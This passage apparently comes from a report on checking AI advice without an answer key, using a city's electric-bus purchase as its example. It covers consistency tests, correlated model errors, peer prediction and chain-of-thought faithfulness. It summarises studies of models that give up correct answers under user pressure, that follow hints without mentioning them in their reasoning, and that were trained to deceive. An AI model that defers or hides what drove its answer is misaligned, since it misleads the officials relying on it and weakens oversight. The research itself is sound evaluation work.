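| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 45% | 15% |

Some agreement would occur by chance. If an agent ignored the data and expected success at random 34% of the time, three runs would match in 0.34³ + 0.66³ ≈ 33% of cases. Opus's runs matched far more often than that, so something in each sample led it to the same verdict. Qwen's runs matched only slightly more often than chance on the samples with no effect, and no more often than chance on the others. All of these percentages are rough because each group had only 20 samples. Matching verdicts can also all be false alarms, and how well agreement predicts correctness is a separate question.

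In another experiment, Liu added one sentence to the instructions, either an optimistic one saying that earlier research pointed to a genuine effect or a skeptical one saying that such forecasts were very unlikely to work. Across 160 samples, some with a real effect and some without, the share of positive verdicts changed a great deal with the added sentence, even though the data were the same.

| Agent | Skeptical sentence | No added sentence | Optimistic sentence |
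|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

These samples were flawed because some sequences of returns repeated, and a few of the agents' models relied on the repetition. Under the assumption least favourable to the finding, the gap between Terra's optimistic and skeptical verdicts was still 42 percentage points, down from 53.

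The added sentence moved the verdicts by 29 to 53 percentage points, even though it gave no details that an analyst could check. It isn't necessarily a mistake for an agent to consider earlier research, since a careful analyst would also want less evidence for an effect that others had already found. But if a city official writes in the prompt that "studies have shown electric buses to be a success", the memo may partly repeat the official's own opinion. The staff could test for this by running the question with and without that sentence.

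Telling the agents what standard of evidence to use also changed their verdicts a lot. Liu instructed the three commercial agents to expect success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no effect at the 5% significance level, after accounting for everything they had tried. False alarms dropped to between 0% and 3%, but the agents missed many more real effects. The share of weak effects detected fell from 74% to 45% for Opus and from 59% to 6% for Sol. Stating a rule makes the basis for a verdict clearer, but it doesn't guarantee a better balance between false alarms and missed effects.

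### Changing the question in a known way

Asking the same question again can't reveal a bias that affects every run. If the system tends to favour whichever option the prompt lists first, all the reruns may agree on electric buses only because the city listed them first. The staff have to change the question to find such a bias.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which the computer scientist T. Y. Chen proposed in 1998. A tester may not know the correct sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits, but knows that sin(π − x) = sin(x). If the program's results for 1.234 and π − 1.234 differ by more than rounding can explain, the program has a fault. The known connection between the two results is called a metamorphic relation, and it is one of the derived oracles that Barr and colleagues describe.

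Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI systems whose answers people can't mark. They write a relation in the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here x₁ and x₂ are questions, f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the system's answers, P is a known connection between the questions, and Q is a connection that must then hold between the correct answers. The staff could use relations like these for the bus question:

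| Change to the question | What should happen |
|---|---|
| List diesel first instead of electric | The recommendation stays the same. |
| Give distances in kilometres instead of miles | The recommendation stays the same. |
| Ask whether to keep diesel instead of whether to buy electric | A yes becomes a no, and the city ends up with the same buses. |
| Double the price of diesel fuel, with everything else unchanged | A recommendation to buy electric does not switch to diesel. |
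| Add a third option that is the same diesel bus at a higher price | The choice between the original two stays the same. |

The fourth row includes the words "with everything else unchanged" because the system might otherwise reasonably infer that an energy crisis had also made electricity more expensive. If the original advice was to keep diesel, the relation doesn't require a switch to electric buses, since even a doubled fuel price may not change the best choice.

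An AI's advice can vary randomly, so if it changes after the staff reverse the options, the reversal may not be the cause. The staff should run both versions several times. If 18 of 20 runs recommend electric buses in the original order and 17 of 20 do so in the reversed order, the results show no sign of a problem. If only 9 of 20 do so in the reversed order, the order probably matters.

A system that recommended electric buses no matter what it was asked would satisfy every row of the table. So the staff also need to test a change that ought to reverse the advice. They could set the price of an electric bus at $20 million and see whether the memo still recommends buying 200 of them.

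### What the relations have revealed

Even a system that far outperforms people at its task can give inconsistent answers to equivalent questions. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, on positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who should win. The program rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Across 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures to between a third and a seventh of what it had been. A violation therefore proves that at least one answer is wrong, but the system may still be a good adviser overall.

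The number of failures found also depends on how testers choose what to test. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm to search for positions that would confuse the strongest version they tested, they found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions. A low failure rate on ordinary questions may therefore not protect against someone who words a question to get the advice they want.

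Their other examples are closer to the kind of advice a city might want. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release defendants on bail, and sometimes it favoured release only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's record. Nobody can be sure what the right bail decision was, but a longer criminal record should not count in a defendant's favour. That model is years out of date, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current systems, but the test works the same way on any system.

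A user can also keep the question the same and challenge the answer. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested this by replying to models' answers with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" and recording whether the models changed them. Some models gave up correct answers under this pressure. Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could separate justified corrections from unjustified switches. The staff can't do this with the bus memo, which has no known correct answer. They can only check whether the system gives a new fact or finds an error when it changes its advice. If it switches to diesel buses without doing either, it is most likely deferring to the user.

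### Forecasts that contradict one another

Forecasts are especially suitable for these tests because probability theory supplies exact relations between them. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a system that contradicts itself by putting Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50% but its chance of surviving the group stage at 40%. They add that the contradiction alone doesn't show which of the two forecasts is wrong.

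Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten such checks. With F(P) for the forecast probability of an event P, three of them are:

- *Negation*: F(P) + F(not P) = 1.
- *Paraphrase*: F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q are two descriptions of the same event.
- *Conditional*: F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q).

For example, a system might estimate a 40% chance that diesel prices will rise, and a 50% chance that the city will raise fares if they do. It should then estimate a 20% chance that both will happen.

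The researchers measure the size of a contradiction by calculating the arbitrage, or risk-free profit, that someone could make from it. Suppose the system gives a 50% chance that battery prices will fall by a third by 2031, and separately a 60% chance that they won't. If it would buy bets that each pay $1 at those prices, a trader could sell it both for $0.50 + $0.60 = $1.10. Exactly one bet would pay out, so the trader would owe $1 and keep 10 cents either way.

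Paleka and colleagues use a different betting rule, in which the profit depends on logarithms. A trader who moves the probability of an event from F to p earns log(p/F) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't. To exploit the contradiction about batteries, the trader moves the 50% to p and the 60% to 1 − p, so that the two add up to 1. The total profit is then

- log(p/0.5) + log(p/0.4) = log(p²/0.2) if prices fall by a third;
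- log((1 − p)/0.5) + log((1 − p)/0.6) = log((1 − p)²/0.3) if they don't.

The guaranteed profit is largest when these are equal, which happens at p ≈ 0.449. Either way the trader makes about 0.01. For any event x and its negation, the general formula is

V = −2 log(√(F(x) × (1 − F(not x))) + √((1 − F(x)) × F(not x)))

The logarithms make contradictions count more near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from adding up to 100%, but their V is about 0.057, more than five times as high. This fits how people use forecasts, since the difference between 1% and 11% can matter much more to a decision than the difference between 50% and 60%.

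The researchers count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks.

### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Consistency would be more useful if it indicated accuracy, and Paleka and colleagues tested this on events whose results were already known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's Brier score and the size of its contradictions. A positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

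| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Forecasters that did better on the conditional check tended to be more accurate on both sets of questions, but on one set, those that did better on the negation check tended to be less accurate. One reason may be that the negation check is easier for a poor forecaster to pass. A system that answered 50% to every question would pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, but it would fail the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

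The link may also reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For the same two sets of questions, the researchers found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 between the Brier scores and the models' error rates on a general knowledge test. When inconsistency was measured by arbitrage, all ten checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores than the knowledge test did. The combined correlations were higher (0.85 and 0.66) on a second measure of inconsistency, which counts how many standard deviations a set of forecasts is from a consistent one. All of these figures come from a small group of 2024 models.

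Paleka and colleagues tested whether reducing inconsistency would improve accuracy. Their forecaster asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A city could use consistency to help decide which of several systems to trust with fuel price forecasts, but making one system's forecasts more consistent won't necessarily make them more accurate.

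### Why contradictions count for more than agreement

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers may also be wrong. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary model of the world in which every country is at the North Pole and covers one square metre. Its answers about geography could be perfectly consistent with each other and all be false.

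In the terms of the test oracle problem, a consistency check based on a correct relation is complete but not sound, meaning that a set of correct answers always passes but some incorrect sets do too. One contradiction is enough to fail a system, but passing any number of checks doesn't prove that it is consistent on untested questions.

Lin and colleagues asked models to compare items two at a time, for example by date, and tested whether the answers fitted a single sequence. No sequence fits if a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A. For DeepSeek-R1, between 1% and 10% of the comparisons in three sets of dates conflicted with the sequence the researchers constructed from its answers. The staff could run a similar test on recommendations. If the system prefers electric buses to diesel, diesel to hybrid, and hybrid to electric, its advice depends on which pair the council asks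 about.

Opposite recommendations contradict each other only if they are based on the same priorities. If the system recommended electric buses in one memo because it gave most weight to clean air, and diesel buses in another because it gave most weight to low fares, the fault is that it did not state the weighting in either memo, or that it chose one at random when the city had not supplied any.

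### When different advice is acceptable

Some variation is informative, but some is harmless, because forecasters with the same evidence may reasonably arrive at slightly different numbers. Paleka and colleagues point out that an election model can still be useful if it gives a candidate 48% in one run and 50% in another. They therefore measure the size of a contradiction instead of failing every forecast that is inconsistent by a fraction of a percent.

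Small differences in the numbers can produce opposite recommendations when two options are nearly equal. Suppose that, on the city's own scale, electric buses score 71 points and diesel buses 70, and that reasonable estimates of winter range could raise or lower the electric score by 5. Some runs will then recommend electric buses and others diesel, even if every run is competent. The split would correctly indicate a close decision. A memo that presented either option as the clear winner would be misleading, even if the system gave the same answer every time.

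The staff can tell a close decision from an unreliable system by having the system report, in each run, how far ahead the recommended option is and what would change the advice. If one memo shows electric buses saving the city $20 million and another shows diesel saving $20 million, a near tie can't explain the difference. The staff can then compare the memos line by line. If the price of a bus is $940,000 in one and $1.4 million in the other, someone can look it up. If the memos use different forecasts for the price of diesel, the staff can calculate the price at which the advice changes. If the memos differ only in how much weight they put on cleaner air, more runs won't settle it, and the council has to choose the weight.

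## What agreement says about correctness

If three AI systems from different companies all recommend electric buses, the council has some reason to believe them. Advisers who are usually right, and whose mistakes are independent, will rarely make the same mistake, so when they agree they are probably all right. Suppose three advisers are each right on 90% of yes/no questions. All three are right 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time, so the probability that a unanimous answer is right is

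0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001) ≈ 99.9%

The argument's first premise is that the advisers are competent. If each were right 40% of the time, a unanimous answer would be right in 0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.6³) ≈ 23% of cases, so agreement would be a reason to do the opposite.

The second premise is independence, which often conflicts with the first. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, review results that began in 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority of a large enough group of competent, independent voters is almost certain to be right. They doubt that huge groups are infallible and argue that competence and independence are fundamentally in tension. One reason is that advisers become competent by studying good evidence, and the best evidence on a subject is often in a few documents that they all read. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where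 all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that the truth usually affects jurors' votes only through the evidence they all saw. This also applies to AI systems that have all read the same road test.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Measuring competence seems to require an answer key, but if the advisers' errors are independent, the rate at which they agree is enough. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two advisers on yes/no questions. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

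A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

This is one equation with two unknowns. A third adviser adds one unknown and two equations, and the three equations together give

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If every pair agrees on 82% of questions, the right-hand side is 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.64 = 0.64. Then 2p₁ − 1 = 0.8, so each adviser is 90% accurate. The advisers don't need to be equally accurate. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

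The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make each adviser only 10% accurate. Three advisers who are nearly always wrong agree just as often as three who are nearly always right, so estimating accuracy from agreement requires assuming that most of the advisers do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, pioneered this kind of estimate for errors in patients' records. Their procedure alternates between estimating the true answers and each observer's error rates, using each to improve the other. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, showed how to rank any number of advisers from their answers, even if some are better at spotting a yes than a no, whereas the formula above assumes that each adviser is equally accurate on both.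 Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, solve for the accuracies three advisers at a time, as in the example. All of these methods need answers to many questions, so the city can't use them on the single question of which buses to buy, but it could use them on a few hundred factual claims about buses.

### When the advisers share a mistake

Now suppose that on 30% of questions all three advisers have picked up the same wrong answer, perhaps from a widely copied article. On the rest they are still independent and 90% accurate. Any two of them agree on

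0.30 + 0.70 × 0.82 = 87.4%

of all questions, and the formula estimates their accuracy as (1 + √0.748) / 2 ≈ 93%. Their true accuracy is 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%. The shared mistakes lowered their accuracy by 27 points and raised the estimate by three.

In this example, a unanimous answer is no more likely to be right than a single adviser's, and both are right 63% of the time. The advisers are unanimous on 81% of questions. When they split two to one, the majority is right 90% of the time, because they split only on questions where they don't share a misconception.

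Adding a fourth adviser makes it possible to partly test whether errors are independent. If they are, (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₃₄ − 1) should equal (2A₁₃ − 1)(2A₂₄ − 1), and a pair that shares mistakes will usually break this equality. Parisi and colleagues use a similar idea to limit the influence of a small "cartel" of advisers who all push the same false answers. But if all four advisers share the same mistakes, every pair agrees equally often, so the equality still holds and the test can't detect the problem.

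Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much can be proved about shared mistakes without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. For example, the city's staff could ask whether an electric bus costs less than a diesel bus over twelve years, and then whether it costs at least as much. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share a mistake, so the rate at which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared error.

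Agreement between two models sets no useful upper limit on the share of their agreed claims that are false. When both models accept a claim and reject its opposite, they might both be right or both be wrong, and their answers look the same in either case. So without further assumptions, everything two models agree on could be false. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on four datasets with answer keys. On three of them, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that between 8% and 37% of the claims a typical pair accepted were false. Contradictions alone were enough to prove only 2% to 11% of the claims false.

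### Asking one model many times

Asking one model repeatedly is easier than finding several advisers. A model's self-consistency is the share of its answers to a question that match its most common answer, and many systems use it as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this measure with 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected for a university course, mostly writing their own prompts. The students asked three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

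For every model and prompt, self-consistency correlated positively but weakly with whether the model's most common answer was right (Spearman correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). The table shows the results for GPQA. "High agreement" means at least 80% of the 50 answers matched.

| Model | Most common answer right, all entries | Entries with high agreement | Right when agreement was high |
|---|---|---|---|
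| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

The largest model's answers agreed with each other most often, but their agreement was the weakest sign of correctness. The model was wrong on 48% of the entries where nearly all its answers matched, and high agreement raised its chance of being right by only four percentage points.

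Some of these errors may come from the test itself, since Ding notes that a few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and compared the most common answer under each order. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on 56% of the questions, and the mini model's did on 35%.

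Ding also ran a small exploratory check of newer models from Anthropic, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall, and was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. High agreement was therefore a much better sign of correctness for Sonnet than for Opus. Ding asked the Claude models for direct answers and couldn't control their temperature, so these figures aren't comparable with the GPT-4.1 results. The main study didn't include models trained to reason at length before answering, as many current models are.

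### Where a wrong consensus comes from

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of giving a particular wrong answer each time someone asks a question. The majority answer from three attempts will be wrong 78% of the time, and the majority from nine will be wrong 90% of the time. Repeating the question gives a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, but this helps only if that answer is right.

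Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to measure how much of the agreement on wrong answers such preferences can explain. For each question, they estimated the model's accuracy and its favourite wrong answers from other students' runs. They then simulated independent answers with those probabilities and kept the simulated runs in which the most common answer was wrong. Their measure is

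φ = (average agreement in simulated wrong runs) / (average agreement in real wrong runs)

For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, about 86% of the answers in a wrong run matched the most common answer, compared with about 79% in the simulation, so φ was about 0.92. Across the three sizes of GPT-4.1, fixed preferences explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open models that the researchers sampled themselves, preferences explained practically all of the agreement on both tests.

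The GPT-4.1 answers came from many students with different prompts, while the open models all received the same prompt under the same settings. This difference could explain why GPT-4.1 appears to have an extra source of agreement on wrong answers that the open models lack. If one student's prompt makes a particular wrong answer more likely and another student's prompt favours a different one, answers within each run will agree more often than the average preferences across runs predict. Zhang and colleagues found that letting preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the unexplained agreement on AIME. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of how people collected the answers. It also can't show why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

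### Different models with the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors among more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second dataset, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

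Random picking is a low baseline for how often models share wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. If a question has the wrong answer marked as correct, two models that answer it correctly also appear to share an error. But the reason for a shared mistake matters little to someone who relies on agreement, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead the whole panel.

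Two things determine how often a pair of checkers will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

F = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept 3.7%. Gorbett and colleagues, who calculate shared errors this way, found that pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' verdicts. The rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under another method it rose slightly. A city may therefore gain more from choosing two accurate advisers than from choosing two from different companies.

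In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Human annotators provided the equivalent of 5.8 independent votes, but the comparison favours them because the correct label for each item was the majority vote of 100 people. A mistake shared by most people would therefore have counted as correct.

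These judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models available in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, though they didn't necessarily give the same wrong answers. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2%, so pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole panel fails. More capable models have come out since, and they may fail together on fewer problems. However, the trend that Kim and colleagues found suggests that their remaining mistakes could overlap more.

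Voting can do worse than the best member of a panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Without an answer key, nobody would have known which model was best, so a vote may still be a reasonable choice for a user with no other information.

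### When wrong answers scatter

Agreement identifies correct answers much better on some questions than on others. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 AIME problems, choosing the model's most common answer gave a correct solution to 11. A panel of four models from different families also solved each problem independently, and choosing the answer most of them reached gave a correct solution to 17. No way of choosing could have done better, because the other 13 problems had no correct solution among the 12. On GPQA, the panel helped much less. It was right on 35.9% of questions, compared with 33.3% for the single model's most common answer, and the difference could be due to chance.

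Liu explains the contrast by how far wrong answers spread out. An AIME answer can be any of a thousand numbers, so two models that go wrong in different ways will almost never land on the same one. In a simplified form, the probability that all M models agree on a wrong answer is

P(all agree and are wrong) = P(all are wrong) × sᴹ

where s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on 20% of questions and s is 0.6, they agree on a wrong answer 0.20 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 2.6% of the time. The measured rate was zero on AIME, 3% on GPQA and 14% on a broad test of knowledge with ten options per question.

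### Using disagreement to direct review

Agreement can help staff who can't check everything decide where to look first, even if it doesn't prove that an answer is right. In Kohli's experiment, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it seemed. But the panel's majority was right on only about 63% of the other 681 items. About 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes were on items where the judges disagreed. A person who reviewed only those items would have checked 68% of the total and could have caught 90% of the mistakes.

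The other 29 mistakes were on items where all nine judges agreed, so reviewing disagreements would not uncover them. Staff should also check a random sample of the unanimous answers. If they check 100 and find 9 wrong, they can estimate that about 9% of unanimous answers are wrong, without assuming that the judges are independent.

The choice of reviewer also matters. Ding simulated a system that passed a question to a larger model whenever a smaller model's answers disagreed. The system was right at most 36% of the time, while GPT-4.1 mini alone would have been right 40% of the time, because the largest model was no better on the hard questions. Agreement was more useful for saving money. A system that stopped asking once the answers had converged needed 60% fewer answers on average, without making more mistakes.

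Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look for mistakes among the claims that two models agree on. Gorbett and colleagues trained a simple program to rank such claims by how likely they seemed to be false. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the top-ranked 10% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The program needed training examples with known answers and did noticeably worse on new kinds of claims. A city that rents a commercial model usually can't see its internal activity.

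### From exam questions to advice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a short correct answer. A choice between buying electric buses now and keeping diesel has only two options, so advisers who are wrong will all give the same answer, and s in Liu's formula is 1. The good results on AIME are therefore a poor guide to whether agreement on a recommendation means it is correct.

Staff can get round this by asking for something more specific, such as the diesel price at which each system's advice would change. If three systems work this out separately and all arrive at about $4.10 a gallon, that is better evidence than three answers of "buy", because they could have given many other prices. Staff would still have to rule out that all three copied the price from one report. Systems that search the web can share sources as well as training, and the exam experiments don't measure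 shared sources.

Removing the options from a multiple-choice question brings it a little closer to open-ended advice. When Chen asked GPQA questions without their four options, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%. Part of the increase probably comes from losing lucky guesses, since at least one of many models is likely to guess right when there are only four options.

Kim and colleagues also studied a task closer to advice, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They counted each rating's difference from a human rating as its error, and these errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. This probably overstates how many mistakes the models shared, because if the human rated an applicant too harshly, every model that rated the applicant fairly would appear to make the same error.

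Forecasts are especially prone to shared error. If a trade dispute makes batteries expensive in 2029, every adviser that expected prices to fall will be wrong, however carefully it worked. Agreement on how to weight outcomes isn't evidence that the weighting is correct. Three systems may all put clean air ahead of low fares because their developers trained them in similar ways, so their agreement gives the council no information about what residents want.

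### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction offers another way to score advisers without an answer key. Economists developed it in the 2000s to get honest answers from people when nobody could check them. It rewards an adviser when its answer helps to predict what other advisers will say, instead of simply rewarding it for saying the same thing. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely a second adviser's answer is before and after reading the first adviser's answer. The first adviser's score is

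S = log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer)

Suppose the expert estimates a 40% chance that the second system will warn about the depot's electricity connection. The expert then reads in the first system's memo that the connection can charge only 40 buses, and raises its estimate to 80%. If the second system does give the warning, the first system scores log(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.69. A vague memo that left the estimate at 40% would score zero.

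Qiu and colleagues build on a proof that honest answers are an equilibrium under this scoring, meaning no adviser can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that all the advisers and experts start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. Qiu and colleagues show that the result still holds approximately when beliefs differ, provided there are many advisers and experts drawn from the same population. They also tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to deceive. Rewarding it with these scores restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

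The method is therefore promising against advisers that lie or leave out what they know. But an honest adviser may believe something false. If all the city's advisers have learned the same wrong figure for winter range, each one's answer will help predict the others', and all will score well. The guarantee also assumes that the other advisers are honest, so it doesn't rule out a group that coordinates its lies. If every adviser swapped "electric" and "diesel" in its answers and the expert knew about the swap, all the scores would stay the same.

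## Whether the record shows the real work, and what happens when checks become targets

Suppose the bus memo includes the sentence "We compared twelve cost studies and tested the result at three diesel prices." The city's staff can't tell from the memo whether the system did either of those things. Even if it did, the comparison may not have affected the advice. "Process" can therefore mean the steps the memo reports, the steps the system took, or the steps that affected the advice, and the staff need different evidence for each.

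| Meaning of "process" | In the bus example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | It opened four of the studies and ran one calculation. | Read the execution record. |
| What the system wrote about its work | "We compared twelve cost studies." | Read the memo and any written reasoning. |
| What caused the conclusion | An official had praised electric buses in the prompt. | Change the prompt, run it again and compare. |

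An execution record is a log of the searches and commands a system ran, the documents it read and the results it got. It is direct evidence of what the system did. It often includes the system's notes, but they prove only that the system wrote them. The record doesn't establish what caused the conclusion. For example, it may show that the system opened a road test report before recommending electric buses, but the system might have recommended them anyway.

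### Written reasoning and real causes

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions a chain of thought must meet to reflect how the model reached its answer. It must be sufficient, meaning it determines the answer. It must be complete, meaning it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer. It must also be necessary, meaning that changing the reasoning would change the answer. Reasoning about fuel savings could be sufficient to justify electric buses but incomplete if the official's praise also influenced the model.

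Researchers usually test for completeness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, and collected 10,276 cases in which the hint had influenced the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. In a 2025 study that Young builds on, the figures were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

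Models acknowledged some hints much less often than others. The rate was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which suggest that someone else favours an answer and are the closest to an official's praise for electric buses. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Final answers are shorter and omit many things, so the gap doesn't prove that the models deliberately hid anything. But a council member who reads only the memo is much less likely to see an acknowledgment than someone who reads the reasoning.

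The percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Three methods of classifying Young's cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for sycophancy hints two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.06). Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that the models actually differ.

### Why long calculations are easier to check

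A model may be able to follow a simple hint without writing about it, but it may have to work in text to follow a hint that requires a long calculation. Scott Emmons and colleagues found this pattern in Google's models in 2025. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model got 60 science questions that it could usually answer. The simple hint was a wrong answer placed in the text around the question, and the complex hint was a rule that the model had to use to calculate the wrong answer.

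All 11 models chose the wrong answer more often when the simple hint pointed to it than when they had no hint. The rate at which they followed the hint without mentioning it was higher than this no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points for the least affected models and by 38 for GPT-5.5. With the complex hint, this gap fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it nearly always mentioned them.

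Dhoot and colleagues measured how much a model needs its written reasoning by comparing its accuracy at decoding a hint with and without it:

necessity = (accuracy with reasoning) − (accuracy when answering immediately)

Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did, since writing out its reasoning raised its accuracy by at most 0.12. So a task that forces one model to show its work may not force another to. The models also tended to write out steps they could have skipped. This is encouraging, but nobody had asked them to hide anything, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model that didn't use a complex hint was unable to or declined to.

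For the bus memo, this suggests that the staff can trust the written steps of a twelve-year cost calculation more than the stated reasons for preferring one option. The AI could lean towards electric buses because the prompt praised them and not show this in its written reasoning, since leaning that way requires no calculation.

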